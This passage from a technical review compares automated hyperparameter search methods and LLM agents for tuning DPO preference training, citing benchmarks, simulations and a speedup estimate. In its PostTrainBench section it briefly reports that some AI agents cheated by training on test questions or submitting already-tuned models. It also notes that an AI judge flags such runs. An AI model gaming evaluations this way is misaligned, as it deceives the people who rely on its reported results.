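The chat benchmarks agreed with each other more than the fixed tests did at every model size. Correlations between the fixed tests were low on average but included strong positive and negative ones, as we would expect if settings that help mathematics can hurt common sense. Averaging the fixed tests therefore gives a ranking that depends heavily on which tests are included. Mahadik and colleagues checked this by redrawing the benchmarks at random, with repeats allowed, and choosing a winner again. The combined chat score gave the original winner in 52% to 94% of redraws, depending on model size, and was more stable than the fixed-test score at every size.

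Both judges scored the same answers, so their agreement from 1.7B upwards suggests that the rankings don't depend on the quirks of one judge. Agreement was weaker on single benchmarks, with a correlation of only 0.45 on MT-Bench at 14B. At 0.6B, the answers may have been too similar in quality to rank reliably, which makes very small models risky stand-ins for larger ones. Agreement also doesn't prove that the judges are right, since both may favor the same superficial features, and testing that requires human judgments.

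A wrong proxy can mislead a search even without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the true outcome rises to a peak and then falls, while an approximate model of it keeps rising. If the peak is 80% of the way along the range, the model scores the far end highest, predicting 90% of the best possible outcome there, but the actual outcome is zero. Holding out separate data does not prevent this. Reward-model over-optimisation is a similar failure within a single training run.

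### Spending runs on repeats

A developer with a fixed budget can either try more configurations or repeat some of them. Training each configuration k times, with new seeds and new prompts, and averaging the scores reduces the noise variance from σ² to σ²/k. If true scores vary across configurations with a standard deviation of τ = 50 points and σ = 25, trying 100 configurations once gives the chosen one an expected true lead of 112 points over the average configuration, compared with 106 for trying 50 twice. With σ = 100, the leads are 56 and 65, so repeating is better.

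Developers can often do better by trying many configurations once and retraining only those that score best. But choosing among these by their new scores is another round of selection, so the reported gain should come from a separate test that wasn't used to choose. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

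## What automated search has gained in practice

An automated search can pick values for a fixed list of settings, or it can rewrite the recipe by changing the data, the loss or the training code. The best search algorithms have beaten random search by a modest margin on a fixed list of DPO settings. Language-model agents that rewrite the recipe have sometimes gained much more and sometimes nothing, though most of that evidence is from tasks other than preference tuning.

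### Five ways to search a fixed space

Random search learns nothing from earlier runs. Mahadik and colleagues compared it with four methods that do learn from them.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) sorts finished runs into a good group and a poor group. It estimates how common each configuration x is within each group, then tries one for which this ratio is high:

p(x | good) / p(x | poor)

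If learning rates near 2 × 10⁻⁶ make up 30% of the good runs and 10% of the poor ones, the ratio is 3, and TPE will be more likely to try values in that region.

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) predicts a range of likely scores for each untried configuration. It checks its predictions against finished runs and widens the ranges if too many scores fall outside them. It then uses the predicted scores and their uncertainty to choose the next configuration.

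Asynchronous successive halving (ASHA) saves time by stopping weak runs early, and it lets a run continue without waiting for all the others to reach the same step. Mahadik and colleagues' version compared runs at steps 400, 800 and 1,600 of 2,031 and kept about half each time. Starting with eight runs then takes 6,831 steps in total, as many as 3.4 full runs.

BOHB combines this kind of early stopping with a model, similar to TPE's, that proposes which configurations to start.

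### Simulated searches over DPO settings

A fair comparison of search methods needs many repeated searches, because a single search can do well by luck. Testing five methods on five model sizes, with 25 repeats of 16 runs each, would take 10,000 full DPO runs. Mahadik and colleagues simulated the searches instead. They used their logged runs to build surfaces that predict the combined chat score for any learning rate and β within the tested range. One surface came from a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth function to the data. The others predicted the score from the nearest one, three or five measured configurations.

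Each simulated search ran two trials at a time for eight times the length of a full run, enough for about 16 full runs. The scores below are in standard deviations across configurations and averaged over the chat benchmarks and model sizes. An asterisk marks a gain whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Surface | Random search, above the average configuration | Extra gain, TPE | Extra gain, CQR | Extra gain, ASHA | Extra gain, BOHB |
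|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1.07 | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.08* | 0.10* |
| Nearest one | 1.22 | 0.04 | 0.09* | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Nearest three | 1.07 | 0.06* | 0.11* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Nearest five | 0.95 | 0.09* | 0.16* | 0.02 | 0.06* |

Only CQR clearly beat random search on all four surfaces. Its largest gain, 0.16, is 17% of random search's lead over the average configuration. If scores are normally distributed, random search would need about 32 runs instead of 16 to match that gain, and about 23 to match BOHB's gain of 0.10 on the Gaussian-process surface. These estimates are rough, but they agree with the advice in Google's tuning guide that random search with twice the budget is a strong competitor.

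The best method changed with model size. On the Gaussian-process surface, CQR gained 0.20 at 8B and ASHA gained nothing, but at 14B ASHA gained 0.29 and CQR gained 0.06. At 1.7B, no method had a clear advantage.

With a budget of one run length, enough for about two full runs, no method differed detectably from random search. CQR makes its first five choices at random, so the budget ran out before earlier results could guide its choices. A developer who can do only a handful of runs therefore has little reason to prefer one of these algorithms over random search.

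The simulations probably overstate how well methods that stop runs early perform. Early stopping needs extra evaluations at intermediate steps, but the simulated budgets count only training time. Evaluation took 29% of the GPU-hours in the real project. The repeated simulations also vary only the search, so they leave out the noise from training seeds that would mislead a real search.

### What partial runs reveal

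Mahadik and colleagues also checked how well scores after about 30% of training predicted the final ranking of configurations. The table shows the rank correlations for each Qwen3 model size.

| Model | Dolci, all eleven benchmarks | UltraFeedback, chat benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 8B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 14B | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Early scores were least informative for the largest models, whose runs take the most compute. A developer who trains 16 candidates to 30% and finishes only the leader uses the equivalent of 5.5 full runs. If the rank correlation between early and final scores is treated as an ordinary correlation, the chosen run's expected lead over the average is 0.85 × 1.77 = 1.50 standard deviations at 4B and 0.63 × 1.77 = 1.11 at 14B. Training five random candidates to the end and keeping the best would give 1.16. On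 this estimate, early selection helps at 4B but gains nothing at 14B unless the developer finishes several of the leaders.

Choosing the early leader often worked better than the correlations suggest. On the 4B model, the configuration leading at 30% of training finished best, whereas copying the best configuration from the 1.7B model gave the worst result. On the 3B and 8B Llama models, the configuration leading at 20% of training finished best. On the 1B Llama model, the configuration that finished best did not take the lead until about 70%.

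Stopping even earlier is risky. For the 1.7B model on UltraFeedback, the correlation was 0.08 at step 96 and 0.72 at step 144. The simulated ASHA and BOHB searches made no decisions before step 400 because chat rankings at step 200 were misleading for the 8B and 14B models.

### Classical methods and language-model agents

A language model has knowledge that TPE lacks, such as which batch sizes suit a GPU. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge makes it a better tuner. The test used autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits training code, runs it and keeps changes that help.

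The task was to pretrain a language model with about 50 million parameters in five minutes. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU and was run with three seeds. Most methods chose values for 14 settings, while one type of agent could change anything in the training code. The score, bits per byte, measures how poorly the model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. The starting configuration scored about 0.991.

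| Method | Can change | Mean best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, Qwen3.5 27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent, Qwen3.5 27B | All the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | All the code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5 27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 15% |
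| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |

When both searched the same 14 settings, the classical methods clearly beat the agent, which made very small changes from one trial to the next and stayed close to the starting configuration. The agent that edited code with Claude Opus 4.6 essentially tied with TPE, since the gap of 0.0002 is far smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.002 between seeds. Being able to change the whole recipe therefore gave this agent no advantage over a good search of the settings.

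TPE improved on the starting configuration almost four times as much as random search did, a far larger advantage than in the DPO simulations. The search covered 14 settings, and more than half of the random trials ran out of memory, while TPE learned to avoid the configurations that caused this. Random search does relatively well in a DPO search over learning rate and β because there are only two dimensions and few ways for a trial to crash.

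Centaur is the paper's hybrid method. It builds on CMA-ES, which draws configurations from a normal distribution and gradually moves and reshapes that distribution towards the better ones. On 30% of trials, Centaur passes the distribution and recent results to a language model, which can replace the proposed configuration. In one trial, the language model changed a batch size from 61 to 64 and replaced long-range attention with a version that uses less memory. The new configuration had the best score so far in that search.

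With Claude Opus 4.6, Centaur improved on the starting configuration by 20% more than TPE did. Its lead with the smaller model was within the noise. Giving Qwen3.5 27B control of 80% of the trials worsened the score considerably, to 0.9902. Ferreira and colleagues also did not count the language models' thinking time towards the budget, which favours the agents and Centaur.

These results may not carry over to preference tuning. In pretraining, loss on unseen text directly measures what the developer is trying to improve. But DPO's validation loss is a poor guide to chat quality, so a search method that minimises that loss more efficiently could reach a bad configuration sooner.

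### An agent that tuned DPO

An agent that can edit the training code is not limited to the existing settings, so its gains can exceed the headroom measured by varying those settings. The automated search that produced the DiscoPOP loss was not limited to them either. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes a test of such an agent on DPO. Prolific recruits paid research participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human input is valuable.

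The agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in autoresearch, tried to improve DPO training of SmolLM2-360M-Instruct on UltraFeedback. It ran 50 experiments of about ten minutes each, and five failed. It varied the learning rate, β, the optimiser's settings, the loss and the amount of noise added to the model's inputs. Its target was preference accuracy, the share of unseen pairs for which training had shifted the model towards the preferred answer. The untrained model scores 0.500 by definition.

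Neither the default recipe, which scored 0.464, nor the agent's final choice, which scored 0.492, beat the untrained model. Experiment 18 reached 0.508, but an attempt to recover that result scored only 0.454. The agent decided whether to keep each change after a single run, so it could easily mistake a lucky result for an improvement.

A researcher then asked the same model to review the 50 experiments and propose something they had not covered. It suggested LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices called adapters. It also suggested keeping only preference pairs with a large difference in score between the two answers. Together these changes raised preference accuracy to 0.628, and doubling the adapters' rank, which sets their size, raised it to 0.648. The researcher spent about five minutes on this, while the autonomous search had taken eight hours.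 The agent had listed LoRA as an idea early in that search but never tried it.

Prolific reran all four recipes with longer training and asked 305 people to compare answers from the resulting models and the untrained one. Prolific's *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* reports the results of 1,507 comparisons. The win rates below exclude ties.

| Recipe | Preference accuracy | Win rate against the untrained model | 95% interval |
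|---|---|---|---|
| Default DPO | 0.464 | 52.7% | 44.2–61.0% |
| Agent's final choice | 0.492 | 52.1% | 43.2–60.8% |
| Adapters and filtered data | 0.628 | 66.4% | 57.6–74.2% |
| Larger adapters and filtered data | 0.648 | 59.7% | 50.9–67.9% |

Only the two recipes that followed the researcher's prompt clearly beat the untrained model. If ties count as half a win, their win rates are 63% and 58%.

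The two recipes did much less well in direct comparisons with the agent's own choice. The one with smaller adapters won 51.2% of them and the one with larger adapters won 46.4%, so neither was clearly better than what the agent had found alone. In a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all ten pairings, the smaller-adapter recipe is 20 Elo points above the agent's choice, which is 33 points above default DPO. With about 125 decisive votes per pairing, each difference has a standard error of roughly 20 points, or more if votes on the same prompt tend to agree. The researcher's prompt may therefore have improved human preference less than the agent's search had.

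The Bradley-Terry ranking also places the smaller adapters above the larger ones, the reverse of their order by preference accuracy. Prolific attributes this to UltraFeedback's GPT-4-generated labels, which may favor long, heavily structured answers more than people do. But the larger-adapter recipe won 52.1% of the direct comparisons between the two, a margin well within the noise. The preference accuracies also came from the short runs, while people judged models trained for longer.

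The experiment shows that an agent can stay within a narrow set of ideas even when it knows of others. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it was one search on one small model. The researcher's prompt also led to two changes at once, so it is unclear whether the adapters or the filtered data helped. The default recipe may also have been a weak baseline, because its learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is an eighth of the best rate that Mahadik and colleagues found for their 0.6B model on the same dataset.

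### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents still more freedom. Each agent receives a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, and has to find data and write the training code itself. The four base models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The seven target benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling, in which the model has to request a software tool in exactly the right format.

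When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5%, and the official versions that their developers had tuned scored 51.1%. To compute the average, each benchmark i has a weight proportional to

1 / (official scoreᵢ − base scoreᵢ)

Closing the whole gap on any one benchmark therefore adds the same amount, about 6.2 points.

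Much of the agents' progress seems to be teaching the model to answer in the right format. Without any training, the base models scored 18.1% with a few worked examples in the prompt. Most of the best agent's advantage over that figure came from function calling, where it raised the score from 1.5% to 75.9%. On the other six benchmarks, the agent closed an average of 27% of the gap to the official models, while adding examples to the prompt closed 28%.

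Agents beat the official models on a few individual targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version, and an agent brought SmolLM3 3B to 91%, compared with 84%. The official models have to do many things well, whereas the agents could sacrifice everything else for one score. An agent also scored 33% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 31% for the official model, but a lead that small could easily be luck when picked from hundreds of runs.

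Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model someone else had already tuned. An AI judge checks for such cheating, and any run it flags receives the base model's score. An agent with more freedom than a search over β has more ways to raise the score without improving the model, so its results need closer checking.

Scores have risen since March. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists official results from version 1.1 of the benchmark, released in July. Claude Opus 4.8 leads with 33.8%, ahead of Kimi K3 with 32.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 28.6%. The best agent now closes 60% of the gap between base and official models, up from 36%. In the paper's own tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 36.4% with some extra guidance and datasets downloaded in advance. Newer models have come out since, so these scores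 probably understate what agents can do now.

Gao, Yu and colleagues also counted how many training attempts each agent made across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, and how many led to an improvement.

| Agent | Score | Training attempts | Attempts that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.2 | 586 | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 | 522 | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 | 140 | 41% |
| RSI-Dojo-35B-A3B | 30.0 | 175 | 35% |
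| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | 202 | 49% |

The agents that made the most attempts scored lowest. GPT-5.4 tended to run many small experiments, such as training adapters on a few hundred examples. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger model to produce training data in 10 of its 28 runs, which GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

RSI-Dojo-35B-A3B is an open model that Gao, Yu and colleagues trained on records of successful post-training sessions, which raised its score from 13.1 to 30.0. Its early gains usually came from correcting the output format and making sure the model stopped at the end of an answer. Later gains came from better datasets, removing unsuitable examples, and further training at a lower learning rate. A sweep over learning rate and β would include only the last of these changes. But these changes mostly improved supervised fine-tuning of a raw base model, which leaves far more room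 for such gains than preference tuning from a good SFT checkpoint does.

### Turning known knobs or widening the space

Some researchers think agents mostly adjust familiar settings, which TPE or random search could do with less compute. Li (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, MLGym, that supports this view, but argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that agents can make real discoveries about a model's design.

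Li's evidence comes from 10,469 experiments that two agents ran over 27 days to detect collisions in dashcam videos. The agents chose a backbone (a pretrained network that reads the images), an encoder that combines the frames, and many training settings. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. The combination of backbone and encoder explained 94% of the variance in scores.

That percentage depends heavily on which experiments the agents ran. It fell to 50% when Li used ten experiments for each combination. Explained variance, like the spread between runs, grows when the sample includes very weak options. The choice of backbone mattered a great deal, since one never scored above 0.556 while the best reached 0.9245. Among experiments that used the best backbone, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance, and the settings and random variation accounted for nearly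 all the rest.

The comparison with random search is also weaker than it looks. After 50 experiments, the agents had reached 0.985 and random search 0.965. (Both exceed the overall best of 0.9245, so this comparison seems to use a different measure.) But Li started counting the agents' experiments only after the last major bug fix. By then the agents had already seen thousands of results and adopted the best backbone, while random search started from scratch.

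Fixing bugs mattered as much as many design choices. The code had been ignoring the chosen loss function, among other faults, and the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245 as the bugs were fixed. The agents could repair experiments that crashed, but people had to find the bugs that silently produced wrong results.

These studies suggest that agents gain most from a few decisions with large effects, such as the choice of data, output format or backbone. Classical methods were at least as good at choosing precise values in the pretraining experiment. Once someone has thought of using adapters or filtering the data, a classical search can also tune the adapters' rank and the filter's threshold. A fair test of an agent would compare it with TPE when TPE can search those added settings too. In Prolific's experiment, the agent's weakness was in deciding which settings to include in the search.

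A more efficient search of a fixed space may add little quality, since going from 100 to 200 random trials added only 12 Elo points in the earlier example. An agent that finds a better dataset or loss could gain more, because those change which scores are possible.

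## An estimate of the ceiling on speedup

Published runs allow a rough estimate of the most an automated search could gain by changing only the settings and not the recipe. The estimate below is an original calculation, not a published result. It covers DPO with two settings, the learning rate and β. It relies mainly on the runs by Mahadik and colleagues with the 4B and 14B Qwen3 models, and on assumptions where their measurements have gaps.

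### How much people tune

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open family of models, gives an unusually full record of tuning by people. The developers began with 11 trials on UltraFeedback, using settings suggested by earlier papers. They started from an early SFT checkpoint with an average benchmark score of 55.7. Both SimPO trials, both PPO trials and the one ordinary DPO trial scored below that. The other six used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log probability ratio by the answer's length. This changes the scale of β, so for a 250-token answer, β = 5 has the same effect as β = 0.02 in ordinary DPO.

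| Learning rate | β | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Only two of the 11 trials beat the SFT checkpoint, so settings from the literature were a poor guide. The middle trial scored 55.2, a normalised regret of 0.2. The developers then tuned the length-normalised version further. For the 8B model, they kept the settings in the last row but raised the batch size from 32 to 128.

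At 70B, they tried four learning rates on one mix of preference data and two on another. With the first mix, 5 × 10⁻⁷ was best at 72.7, and the lower rates all scored about 71.1. With the second, 5 × 10⁻⁷ scored 71.1 and 2 × 10⁻⁷ scored 74.4. They may have done so few runs because each took 1,216 GPU-hours (19 hours on 64 H100s), compared with 80 GPU-hours for an 8B run.

*Olmo 3* (2025) searched over the learning rate and the number of preference pairs, with everything else fixed. It settled on a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the 7B model that answers directly and 8 × 10⁻⁸ for the 7B model that reasons first. These rates differ more than twelvefold, although both models use the same β.

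Other people tune less. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* notes that a grid search can be impractical for general practitioners. The obvious alternative is to copy settings that worked elsewhere.

Three human-tuned baselines cover this range: settings copied from another model, the best of nine runs, and the best of 18 runs, which is the size of the 4B grid. The 11 opening trials for Tülu 3 fall between the two sweeps in size.

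### Headroom above each baseline

The estimate uses the following inputs.

| Input | 4B | 14B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread in Elo points | 295 | 295 | Measured at 4B, assumed at 14B |
| Regret of copied settings | 0.028 or 0.997 | 0.784 | Measured on all eleven benchmarks, assumed to hold for Elo |
| Distribution of scores | Even | Normal | Assumed |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 25 or 50 | 25 or 50 | Assumed |
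| Rank correlation between scores at 30% of training and final scores | 0.85 | 0.63 | Measured |
| Tuning's share of the project | 10%, 30% or 50% | 10%, 30% or 50% | Assumed |

When settings are copied from a model of another size, the headroom is the regret times the spread. For the 4B model, settings from the 1.7B model leave 0.997 × 295 = 294 Elo points to gain, while settings from the 8B model leave only 8. For the 14B model, settings from the 4B model leave 231.

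The headroom above a sweep depends on how the scores are distributed. The simplest assumption is that they are spread evenly over a range S. On average, k random runs then divide the range into k + 1 equal parts, so the best run falls short of the top by

S / (k + 1)

With S = 295, that is 30 points after nine runs and 16 after 18.

The simulated searches provide a check on the assumption that scores are evenly spread. With a budget of about 16 full runs, the best algorithm beat random search by 0.08 standard deviations at 4B and 0.29 at 14B, on the surface fitted with a Gaussian process. A standard deviation is about 84 Elo points, so these gains are worth roughly 7 and 25 points. If scores were evenly spread, 16 random runs would leave only 17 points to gain. The 4B gain is within that limit, but the 14B gain exceeds it, so top scores at 14B must be rarer than an even spread implies.

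For 14B, the estimate therefore uses a normal curve with a standard deviation of 84 and treats the expected best of 100 random trials as the top. The headroom above the expected best of nine runs is 84 × (2.508 − 1.485) = 86 points, and above the expected best of 18 runs it is 84 × (2.508 − 1.820) = 58 points.

| Model | Human-tuned baseline | Headroom (Elo) | Win rate of the best configuration over the baseline |
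|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Copied from 1.7B | 294 | 84% |
| 4B | Copied from 8B | 8 | 51% |
| 4B | Best of nine runs | 30 | 54% |
| 4B | Best of 18 runs | 16 | 52% |
| 14B | Copied from 4B | 231 | 79% |
| 14B | Best of nine runs | 86 | 62% |
| 14B | Best of 18 runs | 58 | 58% |

The figure of 231 for copying from 4B to 14B is probably too high. It comes from a regret measured on all eleven benchmarks, where the rankings of the nine shared configurations at 4B and 14B had a correlation of only 0.23. On the chat benchmarks, which are closer to what Elo measures, the rankings at 4B, 8B and 14B correlated with one another at 0.48 to 0.82. All three correlated negatively with the rankings at 0.6B and 1.7B, so copying from a very small model is still risky.

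A real nine-run grid can do better or worse than nine random runs. At 4B, the shared grid of nine happened to include the best of all 18 configurations across the eleven benchmarks combined. At 14B, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷, below the shared grid's minimum of 1 × 10⁻⁶. Mahadik and colleagues advise extending the range whenever the best setting is at its edge. A competent person who did so at 14B would remove part of the estimated headroom with a few more runs.

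### Allowing for noise

Some of the measured headroom is luck, since Mahadik and colleagues used only one training seed. Rating the same model twice can also give different Elo scores, because their evaluation samples both the model's answers and the judge's verdicts.

A low assumption for the standard deviation of the total noise is 25 points, and a high one is 50. The scores have a variance of about 84², or 7,056, of which noise accounts for 625 or 2,500. The shrinkage factor is the remaining share of the variance, 0.91 or 0.65. Multiplying the headroom by this factor gives the true gain for a search that scores each run once, as the person did. The gain over a nine-run sweep falls from 30 points to between 19 and 27 at 4B, and from 86 to between 56 and 78 at 14B. A search that retests its leading candidates could recover part of the difference.

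### Time saved in tuning

A search can also aim for the quality a person would have reached and get there with less training. Nine complete runs take nine run lengths. Training all nine to 30% and finishing only the leader takes

9 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 3.4 run lengths

which is 2.6 times as fast. For 18 runs, the same method takes 6.1 run lengths and is 3.0 times as fast. These figures assume that the early leader is as good as the run the person would have chosen. That was true at 4B, where the leader at 30% finished first. At 14B, where early scores are less reliable, it is safer to finish the top three. The speedups then fall to 1.9 for nine runs and 2.4 for 18.

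These savings are in compute, and they shorten the wait only if the runs have to queue. An 8B run for Tülu 3 took 10 hours on eight GPUs. On a single eight-GPU machine, the full sweep of nine runs would take 90 hours and the shortened sweep would take 34. With nine such machines, either sweep would take about 10 hours.

Someone who copies settings trains only once, so there is no tuning time to save. The shortened nine-run search takes 3.4 times as long as that single run, so it is worthwhile only if it gives better results.

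For a whole project, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 1.11 if tuning takes 10% of the time, 1.43 if it takes 30% and 2 if it takes 50%. The record of Tülu 3 suggests that 50% is a high estimate. It lists 17 trials of algorithms and settings, including the six at 70B, and 19 comparisons of data mixes and AI judges, and its charts show further data experiments. The project also included supervised fine-tuning and creating the preference data. The number of trials is only a rough guide to time, however, because some runs took far longer than others.

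### Why better quality may have no equivalent in time

A speedup compares how long two methods take to reach the same score. Suppose a run with poor settings levels off at 100 Elo points above the SFT checkpoint, and is 10/t points short of that level after t epochs. It reaches 95 points after two epochs and 99 after ten, but it never reaches 101. If a better configuration scores 101 after one epoch, its speedup at that score is undefined, even though 101 is only one point above the level the poor run approaches.

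DPO runs can get worse with more training. *Olmo 3* reports that performance rises and then falls, with a peak that depends on the task. In the Tülu 3 trials with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and β = 5, training for three epochs scored 3.9 points lower than training for one. A person with badly copied settings therefore cannot expect to close a 294-point Elo gap by training for longer.

More trials can close the gap if the better configuration lies inside the search space. Under the even-spread assumption, going from nine random runs to 18 gains about 14 points, so a search that beats a nine-run sweep by 14 points saves the person nine runs.

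### Results

The table combines the estimates. The true-gain ranges cover both noise assumptions and, for copied settings at 4B, both source models. The speedup ranges run from finishing three leaders to finishing one.

| Human-tuned baseline | True gain at 4B (Elo) | True gain at 14B (Elo) | Tuning speedup | Project speedup, 10% share | Project speedup, 30% share | Project speedup, 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
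| Copied settings | 5–268 | 149–211 | None | None | None | None |
| Best of nine runs | 19–27 | 56–78 | 1.9–2.6 | 1.05–1.07 | 1.16–1.23 | 1.30–1.45 |
| Best of 18 runs | 10–14 | 37–53 | 2.4–3.0 | 1.06–1.07 | 1.21–1.25 | 1.41–1.49 |
| Limit if tuning took no time | – | – | – | 1.11 | 1.43 | 2.00 |

A search can use the saved compute to finish sooner or to improve the model by trying more configurations, but the same compute can't do both.

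The choice of baseline changes the quality estimate most. At 4B with low noise, the gain is 268 points over settings copied from the 1.7B model and 27 over a nine-run sweep. The distribution of scores matters next most. The headroom above 18 runs is 16 points if scores are spread evenly and 58 if they follow the normal curve. Switching between the two noise assumptions changes the gain by a factor of only 1.4. All the figures scale with the spread, which is probably somewhat wider than 295 points, because sixteen runs scattered over an even range cover 15/17 of it on average. Correcting for this would raise the 4B sweep estimates by 13%.

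A project's overall speedup depends more on tuning's share of the time than on the speed of the search. If tuning takes 30% of the time, making it 2.6 times as fast gives an overall speedup of 1.23, and making it instantaneous gives 1.43. If tuning takes 50% of the time, making it 2.6 times as fast gives 1.45.

None of the quality figures is an upper bound for a search that can change the recipe. Tülu 3's final preference data beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B, and tuning the learning rate or β could not have produced those data. But being able to change the recipe does not guarantee a larger gain, as Ferreira and colleagues found with agents that edit training code.

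### Optimisers whose claimed speedups shrank

Research on pretraining has tested how much a weak baseline can inflate a speedup. Papers often claim that a new optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates, trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

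They tuned every optimiser separately. Starting from published settings, they varied one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. For the larger models they retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale. To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss and calculated how much more data AdamW would need to match the other optimiser's loss.

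Against the tuned baseline, the largest speedup was about 1.4, and it fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. A speedup of 2 saves 50% of the training data, while 1.4 saves 29% and 1.1 saves 9%, so most of the larger claimed savings disappeared. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon, a leading alternative to AdamW, still had a lower loss, but its benchmark average was no better, at 67.0% compared with 67.2% for AdamW. The paper that introduced Soap, another alternative, was one of the few that had tuned AdamW independently, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 was the closest to the retested figures.

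Part of the explanation is that many papers had copied AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that tuning this one setting on a model with 100 million parameters made AdamW up to twice as fast. A search compared against the copied recipe could therefore have correctly reported a twofold speedup, but someone who had already tuned the learning rate would have gained far less. The DPO estimate is similar, with a large gain over poor settings copied from elsewhere and a small gain over those found by a modest sweep.

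The comparison is limited because copied settings are a weaker baseline for DPO than for pretraining. In pretraining, Wen and colleagues fit a rule that predicts good settings from the model's size and the amount of data. For AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the settings it predicted gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they found. Mahadik and colleagues found no reliable rule of this kind for DPO.

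The optimiser results also cast some doubt on the savings from partial runs. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimisers could reverse as the learning rate fell, and they recommend comparing only finished runs. In the DPO runs, the learning rate was still at 78% of its peak after 30% of training. Mahadik and colleagues checked early rankings against final ones, but only across settings of a single method. A search that also compares different losses or optimisers would need its own check.

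### Evaluation time and larger models

The tuning speedups above leave out evaluation time, which shorter training does not reduce. At 4B, evaluating 18 configurations at 11 points each during training took 723 GPU-hours, or about 3.7 per test, compared with 99 for a complete training run. If each candidate is tested once at 30% of training and the leader is tested again at the end, the speedup for a nine-run sweep falls from 2.6 to 2.5. At 0.6B, a test takes about as long but a full run takes only 23 GPU-hours, so the speedup falls to 2.1. Collecting human judgments would add time that automating the choice of settings would not remove.

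A harder objection is that models of 4 and 14 billion parameters may not represent the largest ones. The estimated headroom above a sweep is larger at 14B than at 4B, but that difference depends on simulated searches and an assumed Elo spread, so it does not establish a trend. Settings still mattered in the 70B runs for Tülu 3. On the second data mix, the better learning rate gained 3.2 points, nearly as much as the 3.3 points gained by replacing UltraFeedback.

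Larger models could move the baseline in either direction. Their runs take more compute, which encourages smaller sweeps and more copying of settings. But their developers have more experience and more to lose from a bad run, so they may tune more carefully than the nine-run baseline assumes. The formula for project speedup is the same at any size, but its result depends on how much of a large developer's schedule goes to tuning. Neither *Tulu 3* nor *Olmo 3* gives that share, even for open models.
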